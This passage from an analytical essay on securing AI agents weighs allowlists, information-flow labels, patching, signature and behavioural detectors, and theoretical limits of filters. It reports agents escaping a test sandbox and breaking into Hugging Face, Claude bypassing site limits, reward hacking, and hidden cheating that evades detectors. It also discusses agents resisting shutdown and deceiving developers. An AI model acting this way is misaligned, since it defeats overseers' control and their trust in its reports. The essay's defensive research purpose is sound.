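Kim and colleagues measured the downside with a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol. They gave it 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks, ran each three times, and compared Flowsh with fixed allowlists of varying strictness. Nobody was available to approve exceptions in the runs below.

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
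|---|---|---|---|
| Everything permitted | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard allowlist | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict allowlist | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The last column describes a worst case, in which Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once malicious text reached it. The 100% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-6.2 Sol would fall for such an attack. The assumption is useful for testing limits that are supposed to hold against a hostile agent, because the result doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

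The strict allowlist made the agent almost useless on the command line, whereas Flowsh blocked all the attacks and left the agent far more useful. Flowsh hindered the agent almost exclusively on tasks that required both untrusted and confidential data. The agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks, but all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data. Many of the jobs people want an assistant for, such as answering email from strangers, require both untrusted and confidential data.

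Human approval recovers much of this loss. When a person could authorise blocked actions, Flowsh's completion rate on office tasks rose to 88.2%, with about 1.2 requests per completed task. But this experiment assumed that the approver never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

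Flowsh also treats the model as trusted until it reads something untrusted. Under the policy in these tests, an agent that had read only trusted files could send confidential ones anywhere. This policy is reasonable if the danger comes from outsiders, but it offers little protection against an agent with harmful aims of its own.

Designs that fix the plan in advance do badly when the agent has to change course. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks that can't be fully planned beforehand, such as a purchase where the checkout page turns out to require a login. Without any defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of them. A defence that chose the necessary tools at the start and disabled the rest reduced this to 8%, and one that could revise its plan reduced it to 30%. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a complete program before it reads any outside data, completed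 none of the tasks with any of the four main models. It had done well on an older set of 97 tasks, of which only 6 required replanning. The four models are now old, but a more capable model wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the design would still commit to a plan too early.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, got much better results on AgentDyn by checking where each value in an action came from. For example, if a user wants to buy the same shirt again, the product number must come from the user's order history, not an advertisement. When the system blocks an action, it reports which condition failed and which sources the agent may use. With this system, the open-weight model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded.

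The explanations accounted for most of the benefit. With the same policies but no second chance after a violation, the completion rate was 36.2% lower than with no defence. A generic error message left it 10.5% lower, and a specific explanation made it 6.5% higher. This is encouraging for honest agents that make mistakes or are tricked, but a hostile agent would also learn from the explanation which actions were still allowed. The policies were closely fitted to the work, since a language model wrote them for each task from hand-checked examples. An agent that accepts any request would need good policies for tasks that nobody has seen before.

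Labels have another drawback, which grows as agents work together. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it passes on may carry the same restriction. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this, run without a language model. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread of restrictions but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that somebody must be able to relax a label when it is safe, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that these designs are meant to avoid.

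### When a permitted act does harm

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to an advantage of explicit permissions that bears directly on whether a defence gets steadily safer. If the policy keeps its meaning and the system enforces it correctly, then removing a permission never makes a forbidden act possible again. Let P be the set of permitted acts and d(a) the damage that act a can do. The worst damage from a single act is

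D(P) = the largest d(a) for any a in P.

Removing actions from P can lower D(P) but can't raise it. Average harm may still rise if the agent replaces a removed action with a more damaging one that is still permitted.

Adding a rule to a list of forbidden acts also shrinks P. However, the owner of a short allowlist can go through it and find the worst act on it, which is impossible with a list of forbidden acts because P then contains everything that nobody has thought of.

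This advantage depends on each permission covering something small and predictable. Permission to use a command line covers any program the agent can find or write. Actions that are harmless individually can also do damage in combination. Even simple commands can have unexpected uses. Anthropic's coding agent once allowed a command for testing network connections to run without approval, and a researcher showed that an attacker could use it to leak private data. The policies people want are also vague. A computer can enforce "do not write to this folder", but "do not share sensitive data" requires a judgement about what is sensitive. General agents are valuable because they can handle work that nobody has specified in advance, which also makes it hard to list everything they need.

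The two leading American developers removed a very broad permission, live web access, in autumn 2026 after agents had misused it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Both companies took away an option instead of adding another detector. An agent with no connection can't misuse the live web, however well it hides its behaviour. Removing access is easier in training and testing than in a product, because many customers want an agent so that it can use the web for them.

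Actions that are not permitted must also be impossible in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a restricted test partly through a shared service they were allowed to use to download software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply sound principles, since the service could make unchecked outside requests. That diagnosis is plausible, but it makes the principles hard to test, because people can describe almost any escape afterwards as a failure to apply them. The paper accepts that barriers are difficult to build when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

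## The argument that a blocked agent finds a close substitute

Lists of forbidden acts and allowlists both leave some harmful acts possible. How much this matters depends on whether an agent will find these acts. A well-known argument in AI safety, from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, gives a reason to expect that it will. Arbital was a website that explained technical subjects, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.

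The agent in this argument scores every option it can think of and picks the one with the highest score. Its developers dislike the result, so they add a penalty that rules out a region of options. The agent then picks the best remaining option, which often lies just outside the region and has the same fault, because options similar to the forbidden one tend to score well for the same reasons. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option closest to a forbidden one that still serves the agent's aim and breaks no rule.

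Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a brain state. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As the developers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any event that involves giving people heroin, but the AI soon has another plan.

| What the AI plans | What the developers then penalise |
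|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give them cocaine | Each drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to do it | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

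After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough to stop the developers from editing it, and notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, which no penalty covers. The developers in this story have the advantage of seeing every earlier plan before the AI carries it out, and a deceptive agent would give them less warning.

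### Scores, harms and patches

Let U(x) be the agent's score for option x and B the set of blocked options. The agent chooses

x* = the option outside B with the highest U(x).

This rule doesn't include H(x), the harm an option does. When the developers add x* to B, the score of the agent's choice can't rise, but the harm can rise or fall.

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the agent scores each option by the monthly saving.

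| Option | Score (monthly saving) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | $900 | $50,000 |
| Move the backups to a disk that the company wipes every night | $880 | $50,000 |
| Delete old customer records | $850 | $200,000 |
| Compress old log files | $400 | $0 |

The agent first deletes the backups. When the company blocks this, the agent moves them to the temporary disk, which causes the same harm. When a second patch blocks the move, the agent deletes customer records instead, and the harm rises to $200,000. After a third patch blocks that too, the agent compresses log files, and the patches finally work.

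If developers block one option at a time, they need one patch for each harmful option that scores higher than the best harmless one. Here that means three patches and $300,000 of damage. A broader rule requiring the backups to stay recoverable would have made one patch unnecessary and prevented $50,000 of the damage. The company could also have avoided the problem by offering the agent a harmless option worth more than $900, such as a cheaper supplier.

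Sometimes the best harmless option scores nothing, because the agent can't do the task honestly. This may be partly why the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they looked for solutions. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) points out that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

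### What the argument depends on

For the argument to hold, the agent's aim must still favour the harm after the patch. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly and needn't keep correcting its goal. Nobody has such an exact definition of a good outcome for people. Even the single word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules.

The argument also requires that an agent have more options than developers can check. If developers forbid an agent to play in the centre square at noughts and crosses, they can check that none of the other eight squares is a close substitute. They can't check everything an agent might do with a command line.

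Finally, the agent must be able to find the substitute, which doesn't always take much skill. Arbital describes a hypothetical weak chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

People often respond to laws in this way, by doing the nearest thing that is still legal. Eurisko, an early AI program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, did something similar in a naval wargame. It found that warships could be used as fuel tenders, which could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make this less effective. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. Such loopholes are easy to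 find in a game, because its designers can forbid things only through written rules.

### Why greater capability can reopen a closed problem

Suppose the company replaces its storage agent with a more capable one that can also save $890 by persuading the finance department to cancel the backup contract. All three patches are still in force, but none covers this action. The agent prefers it to compressing log files, so the company loses its backups again.

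Arbital's *Patch resistance* generalises the point. It calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes will just move it elsewhere, and warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

Some harmful acts resist patching because they help with almost any goal. An agent can usually achieve more if nobody switches it off, so it may delete the function that shuts it down. If its developers penalise this, it can add a function that restarts it. If they penalise running after a shutdown, it can build a second agent to continue the work.

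The other source is that human values are complicated, so a simple goal with a few exceptions will keep missing something. Arbital compares this to early attempts to make computers reason about causes. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there was an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Researchers who used ordinary logic had to add one special case after another, until causal models made the exceptions unnecessary. So a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable, but solving it will probably require a different approach.

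Nate Soares, who has co-written a book with Yudkowsky, applies the argument to deception in *Deep Deceptiveness*. Developers can train an agent to avoid thoughts that look deceptive. But if deceiving the developers would help the agent, a more capable version may get the same benefit by combining general problem-solving skills that don't look deceptive individually. Developers can't train those skills away without making the agent much less useful. Soares supports this with an invented story that he calls unlikely, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often to expect one.

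A more capable agent also has new harmless options, which the argument tends to leave out. If the better storage agent finds a way to save $950 without losing any data, it will choose that and the old patches won't matter.

### Learning the lesson behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. Armstrong proposed that the owner give the robot the whole list of rules and have it work out what they have in common, rather than keep adding rules forever.

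This is easy with vases. Armstrong hoped it might also work with more varied rules, such as not vacuuming the cat, not using bleach on paintings, and not obeying people who are drunk. An AI might infer from enough of these rules that it shouldn't imprison small children, even though no rule mentions children. He wasn't sure this was possible, and he worried that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

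Readers of the post disagreed about which lesson an AI would learn. One pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. Another replied that the simplest lesson is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit its experience better than what they meant to teach. A third reader found the example unrealistic, since a child told off for breaking a white vase knows not to break the others, and people who write patches usually make them at least fairly general. In a later comment, Armstrong wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

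His later work on extending concepts to new situations explains part of the difficulty. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that an old concept sometimes has one natural successor and sometimes several. "Temperature" led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. A list of patches can be just as ambiguous, and the developers may not discover which lesson the AI has learned until it meets a case where the possible lessons would lead it to act differently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers still lack a principled way to predict from an agent's training how it will behave in new environments.

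### Agents that don't maximise a fixed score

In a comment on Arbital's article, the researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an AI told to maximise something, with a list of exceptions, was bound to fail. But he thought sensible developers wouldn't build one, because if they can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. One proposal was an agent that does whatever a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky replied that even this agent would probably turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the details.

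An agent that is uncertain about its goal may respond differently to a prohibition. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot that tries to do what a mother wants but has to find out what that is. When she blocks the door and shouts at it not to take the children to the park, it concludes that she doesn't want them to go, so it has no reason to look for another exit.

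In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that under this approach the agent may try to settle its uncertainty by unacceptable means, such as scanning people's brains, and may stop accepting correction once it feels sure. He puts more hope in motives that apply to actions directly. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. An agent that filters its actions using a slightly wrong idea of honesty may still reject nearly all the dishonest ones, whereas an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal is drawn towards the cases where the goal is wrong.

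Carlsmith accepts that this doesn't defeat the argument. People will also want agents that pursue long-term results, such as making money for ten years without breaking the law, and an agent pursuing money will push against the limits of what counts as "breaking the law". He thinks the danger is greatest when an agent has very many routes to power, so he also wants to limit the agent's options.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach in *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its models should behave. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations, but it keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious or judgement may not be reliable enough. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles instead of mechanically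 following specific rules.

However, training on human judgement often still relies on a score. Commonly, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used this method to train a model to write a counsellor's replies. The model learned habits that the reward model overvalued, and by the end of training it began about 60% of its replies with "Okay".

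Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training with a second language model that monitored the replies for such habits and could add one penalty every five steps. Penalised habits became much rarer, though the most common one never quite disappeared. The trained model scored 3.84 on a separate test of counselling quality, compared with 3.39 without penalties. Repeated patching can therefore work even while new faults keep appearing. However, these faults were visible in the replies and did little damage before the second model penalised them, which made patching easier than it would be with a deceptive agent.

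The same study also gives some evidence about Armstrong's hope. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs of replies that illustrated the known faults. A model trained against the new version exploited it too, mostly in different ways, so the retraining hadn't generalised enough to cover the new faults.

### Where the pressure comes from

A person trying to get past a filter has motives that the defender didn't create and usually can't change. If one attack fails, they may give up or look for an easier target. The blocked agent need not be hostile to the defender and may not even know that a rule exists. The storage agent moves the backups to save money, the same reason it deleted them. Its developers also pay for its search, and making it better at its job may also make it better at finding gaps in the rules.

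But developers have some control over an agent's goals, which defenders rarely have over those of human attackers. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* recommends that developers never run a search for harmful plans while relying on it to find nothing, because one part of the system would then be working against another. They should still install barriers, but only as a fallback.

Hochberg's mathematical model of training shows why it matters whether a patch changes the agent's incentives or only punishes what a detector catches. Suppose an agent faces a task that it can't do honestly. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for the effort, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05. The detector catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating.

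| | Cheat openly | Cheat and hide it | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No reward if the detector catches it | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 |
| No reward for cheating at all | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |

The first patch makes hidden cheating the best choice. In general, hiding pays better than cheating openly whenever

detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for hidden cheating > cost of hiding.

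Giving up would be the agent's best choice only if the detector caught more than 90% of hidden cheating. The patch works better on tasks the agent knows it can do. If honest work on such a task takes 0.2 in effort, it yields a net 0.80, which is more than hidden cheating now yields.

If developers remove the reward altogether, for example by repairing the flawed test that the agent exploits, giving up becomes the agent's best choice, however weak the detector is. Hochberg's conditions follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet tested whether they hold when developers train language models. In practice, developers mostly repair the flaws that their detectors reveal, so they may leave in place the rewards for cheating that their detectors miss.

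## Can a rule catch variants it has not seen?

If a rule matched only the act that prompted it, an agent could get past it by doing the same thing slightly differently. People who favour rules expect a rule written after one failure to protect against many related ones, while those who argue from close substitutes assume that the rule usually leaves some equally bad act uncovered. Antivirus engineers have faced this question for more than 30 years.

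### From fixed viruses to changing ones

Early computer viruses copied themselves exactly, so a scanner with a short run of bytes from one copy could recognise all the others. Virus writers then began to scramble most of the program with a key that changed from copy to copy. Two copies now had few bytes in common, although they did the same thing when they ran. But each copy still needed a decoder, a short piece of readable code that unscrambled the rest, and scanners could look for that.

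Attackers then began to vary the decoder too. *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009) describes how a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released a "Mutation Engine" that gave every copy of a virus a different form. Others later built similar tools for attacks on servers, so an attacker no longer needed much skill to use polymorphism.

Antivirus companies responded by making the virus unscramble itself. The scanner runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and checks the code that appears in memory against its signatures. This works well if the unscrambled code is the same every time, so some virus writers turned to metamorphic code, which rewrites its own instructions in each copy and never returns to a common form.

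### Cohen's proof

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen, who did some of the first academic work on viruses, asked whether a program could recognise every virus without error. He showed that this is impossible, by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction:

1. Suppose a detector D can examine any program and always answers correctly, with "virus" if the program would spread and "harmless" if it wouldn't.
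2. Someone writes a program C that includes a copy of D and uses it to examine C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C stops without spreading. If D answers "harmless", C copies itself into other programs.
4. Both answers are wrong, so D can't exist.

Improving D doesn't help, because someone could write a new C for the improved version.

However, the proof shows only that every detector gets at least one program wrong. It gives no estimate of how many, and attackers may have no use for those programs. The proof also doesn't rule out a detector that makes only one kind of error. For example, a detector could flag every program that it can't show to be harmless within a minute. It would never miss a virus, but it would raise false alarms on harmless programs that are hard to analyse.

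Cohen's detector also has to predict what a program will do, whereas a mechanism that blocks the program's attempt to copy itself as it happens does not. This is a reason to check an AI agent's actions when the agent requests them instead of trying to predict them.

Even where perfect detection is possible in principle, it may take too long. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Diomidis Spinellis that reliably identifying viruses of limited length is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Most viruses may be much easier to identify than the worst case.

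### How much attack code can vary

In an extension of their 2007 study, Song and colleagues measured how much attackers can vary their code in practice. They examined shellcode, a small program that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw. They ran one sample through six tools that disguise shellcode, making 10,000 variants with each. They then compared the variants' decoders, because attackers find these the hardest part to disguise.

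Their first measure, variation strength, is how widely the bytes differ between variants. If each decoder has d bytes, and λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the bytes' covariance matrix, then

variation strength = (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + … + √λ_d) / d.

Each square root is a standard deviation, so a tool that always produced the same decoder would score zero. Random bytes score about 74, which is the standard deviation of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 255.

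This measure scores a tool too highly for moving the same block of code to a new position. Song and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average distance between two decoders after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible. They reduced this distance when some bytes never changed, then divided the product by the score for random bytes.

| Source of the bytes | Score |
|---|---|
| ADMmutate | 0.96 |
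| CLET | 0.69 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 0.67 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 0.46 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 0.10 |
| Call4dWord | 0.08 |
| Random bytes from the lower half of the range | 0.50 |
| Random bytes from the full range | 1.00 |

ADMmutate's decoders varied almost as much as random bytes. They all shared four bytes, but Song and colleagues thought that was too few for a signature. They also found no feature common to all six tools, so a signature for one tool wouldn't work on the others.

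The score poorly predicts how easily a signature would catch a tool. CLET ranked second, yet all its decoders contained the same nine-byte string, which a scanner could look for. Random bytes drawn from half the range scored only 0.50, although they contain no pattern.

Song and colleagues also searched for new code that behaves like part of a decoder. Their program started from about 45,000 known examples, repeatedly altered ten-byte sequences, ran the results, and kept those that rewrote memory close to themselves. After several weeks it had found about two million sequences and wasn't slowing down. The three-byte combinations in these sequences were spread across the whole range of possibilities, so a scanner had almost no useful short fragments to look for.

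They concluded that modelling such code with signatures is "likely an intractable problem". A defender who keeps refining a description of past attacks may never have one that covers future attacks. Like Ranum, they thought describing normal activity might be more reliable.

The results support this conclusion for byte signatures, although the search is weaker evidence than the comparison of tools. This is because the search found only two million of about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte sequences, and a working decoder has to do much more than rewrite nearby memory. The two million sequences had little in common as bytes, but a simple test of what they did when they ran was enough to pick them out, which suggests that a detector could check behaviour instead.

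### Invariants that the target imposes

Newsome, Karp and Song had been more hopeful about signatures in *Polygraph* (2005). They pointed out that a worm is harder to disguise than a virus. A virus is a file that somebody runs, so its author can disguise nearly all of it. But a worm has to enter a server through a particular flaw, so part of the message it sends must take the form that the server's software requires.

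An attack message may need certain keywords to make the server run the faulty part of its program. It usually also has to overwrite an address in memory with one of a few values that work. An attacker can disguise the rest, but without these parts the attack fails. Newsome and colleagues examined more than 15 known flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them required some fixed content.

The fixed parts are often short, and many also appear in harmless messages. In one attack on the Apache web server, the longest fixed string was the name and version of the web protocol. A rule that matched this string would have flagged 92.5% of ordinary traffic. Polygraph therefore combines several fragments. It can require all of them, either in any order or in a set order, or add up a score that gives more weight to fragments rare in harmless traffic.

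To test this, Newsome and colleagues assumed a perfect disguise, with random values in every byte the attacker could vary. The table gives false alarm rates for attacks on Apache and on BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses.

| What the signature requires | False alarms, Apache | False alarms, BIND |
|---|---|---|
| The best single fragment | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| All fragments, in any order | 0.0024% | 0% |
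| All fragments, in a set order | 0.0008% | 0% |
| A high enough weighted score | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

Every signature in the table detected every variant. In the Apache test, which used about 125,000 ordinary connections, the strictest signature raised one false alarm and the loosest about ten.

Polygraph needed only three samples of a worm to produce these signatures. With two, it included features that the samples shared by chance, and its signatures missed every new variant. It also tolerated some mistakes in the samples. When Newsome and colleagues mixed five samples of a worm with 20 harmless connections, all the methods still produced signatures that caught every variant. They acknowledged that an attacker could mislead the system by planting false patterns in the samples.

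The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Song and colleagues measured code that attackers write and can rewrite freely, while Newsome and colleagues looked for the parts of an attack that the target requires. A rule is more likely to cover unseen variants if it depends on something the attacker can't change. But each invariant in Polygraph is specific to one flaw, so a signature for one flaw may offer no protection against attacks on another.

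### Detecting what code does when it runs

Some detectors look for what an attack has to do, whichever flaw it exploits. Polychronakis (2009), in *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks using Network-level Emulation*, presents one, Nemu, which runs incoming network data as a program on a simulated processor and looks for behaviour typical of shellcode. For instance, shellcode that unscrambles itself has to read its own scrambled contents, however its decoder is written.

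Nemu ran on several working networks for more than a year. It detected over 1.2 million attacks and raised no false alarms, without a signature for any particular flaw or attack. This is strong evidence that rules about behaviour can generalise much better than rules about bytes. However, Nemu's miss rate is unknown, because nobody had a complete list of the attacks on those networks.

Behavioural invariants can also disappear when attackers change their approach. Newsome and colleagues had already described attacks that make a server run code from its own software libraries. A detector like Nemu might have nothing to recognise in an attack built entirely from existing code, because the attacker wouldn't need to insert a program.

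### Agents and their harmless twins

*Detecting Shadow AI* tested both a signature detector and behavioural rules on 12 agents that belonged to no known product. The signature detector missed all 12. The task was relatively easy, because the methods only had to identify whether a program was an AI agent.

One behavioural rule flagged any general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, that had an open encrypted web connection and had started a command line. A broader version applied to all programs. The study's own detector combined behaviour with other evidence, including settings and the online service a program contacted. It recognised these services from a list of 184 entries for language model providers.

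| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures of known products | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Combined detector | 12 | 0 |

Three of the four false alarms came from "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as a catalogue of software packages. The fourth came from a routine software installation.

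The study uses these twins to make a general argument. Let β(p) be everything a detector records about the behaviour of a program p. If an agent a and a harmless program b have the same record, then

β(a) = β(b), so f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

for any detector f that uses only this record. The detector must either miss the agent or flag the harmless program. A more detailed record, for example one that includes the timing of messages, might separate some of these pairs.

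The combined detector's perfect score is the majority result over five runs, and two of the agents went undetected in two of those runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, the detector missed one agent. They had also corrected the detector after it made mistakes on five of the test cases. It then missed all three cases in a separate, harder group, one of them because the agent used a service that wasn't on the list.

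The sample was also very small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100% for the combined detector and from 43% to 95% for the main behavioural rule. These ranges overlap, so the test can't reliably rank the two. Above all, the agents were simple scripts that sent harmless commands on a schedule and did not adapt. The researchers designed the detector for users who weren't trying to hide anything.

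Detecting harm is more difficult than detecting agents. The combined detector could distinguish agents from their twins by the service they contacted, but a company already knows which service its own agents use. The company needs to distinguish its agents' harmful actions from their harmless ones. An agent may delete a file at a user's request or to hide a mistake, and the command may be the same in both cases.

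Suppose 1,000 deletions leave identical records and 10 of them are harmful. A fixed rule that uses only those records must either miss all 10 or flag all 1,000. More rules based on the same records wouldn't help. The defender would need other information, such as what the user had asked for.

### Theoretical limits of filters for language models

A filter can fail even when harmful and harmless inputs differ, if telling them apart takes too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this for filters that screen a language model's prompts or answers.

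Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In one well-known type, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. As far as anyone knows, this takes t squarings, one after another, and using more computers doesn't speed it up. The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut, because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n. A model that has time for t steps can solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't.

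Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there can be a source of harmful prompts, and a model that acts on them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. In effect, a puzzle hides the harmful request, so the prompt looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that the filter can't use the model's internal workings. The second assumption is often realistic, since developers want filters to use little compute. The least realistic assumption is that somebody has built the model to look for locked requests and obey them.

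Ball and colleagues accept that such a model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked just as artificial. In 2016, for example, someone used such a weakness to steal more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

If the model shares a secret with the attacker, giving the filter more time doesn't help. The result then holds for every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Two copies of a deceptive agent might be able to share such a secret if nobody could inspect the model.

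Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. However, they choose the definition of harm to fit the model, and nobody could work out in a reasonable time whether an answer meets it. Many harms are much easier to recognise, such as a command to delete a live database. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan.

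These results are stronger than Cohen's in one respect, because a single model defeats every filter within the stated limits, whereas his proof requires a new program for each detector. They show that a filter without access to a model's internal workings can't guarantee safety for every possible model, but not that filters fail on the models people use. Cunningham and colleagues' detector reads a model's internal activity, so the main theorem doesn't cover it, though the detector could still fail for other reasons.

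### Do the discoveries of late 2026 change this?

These theorems hold only if certain computations remain hard, and AI systems made progress on several hard problems in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. It held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

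exp(n / √log n),

which grows only a little more slowly. For a million variables, √log n is about 4.

Ball and colleagues don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new algorithm doesn't break the cryptography they rely on. Breaking a one-way function in the relevant sense means reversing it in polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

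The refutation matters more for Spinellis's result about viruses, because it removes the main reason for the common assumption that NP-complete problems must take exponential time. But it doesn't show that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), so there is still no known method that makes the worst cases easy.

In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but they said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. If the weaknesses let someone quickly find the prime factors of n, that person could solve the time-lock puzzle above without waiting, which would undermine one version of Ball and colleagues' proof. The general result would probably still hold,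 because Ball and colleagues also describe newer puzzles based on "learning with errors", a problem that may resist even quantum computers.

### Does harmful conduct have observable invariants?

The proofs concern worst cases, so they can't establish how well rules will generalise to the agents that companies use. How well they do depends on whether variants of the same harmful conduct share a feature that a defender can observe. That feature must also be rare in harmless work, and the agent must be unable to alter the defender's record of it.

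The answer probably varies with the type of harm. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Harm | What every version has in common | How well a defender can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying live data | The stored data changes or disappears | Well, at the database, though legitimate deletions look similar |
| Leaking confidential data | Information reaches somebody who shouldn't have it | Partly, because the same information can take many forms |
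| Filing a false report | The report differs from what happened | Only where independent records exist |
| Doing deliberately poor research | The work is worse than the agent could have done | Poorly, because honest mistakes look the same |

The first case resembles the one in Polygraph, because the database determines what a successful deletion requires, however the agent disguises its commands. In the last case, a rule based on one piece of bad research might be almost no help in detecting the next.

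Researchers could test whether rules catch unseen variants by having several agents cause the same type of harm in an isolated system while trying to avoid detection. They would write rules from some agents' attempts, then test them on other agents' attempts and on harmless counterparts. Repeating the test with more and more samples would show whether the miss rate keeps falling or levels off. In Valizadeh and van Dijk's model, it must keep falling for total harm to stay limited. Researchers should also compare rules about an agent's commands with rules about its effects on a database or network. If only the rules about effects kept working on new agents, defenders would know which failures are worth turning into rules and what those rules should measure.

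## What new rules cost in false alarms

A rule broad enough to catch unseen variants of a bad act will usually flag some harmless acts too. Even a narrow rule that rarely does this can raise many false alarms when agents perform a million actions a day. Someone has to review each alarm or accept that the rule will sometimes block legitimate work, as when a spam filter blocks a genuine email.

### The base-rate calculation

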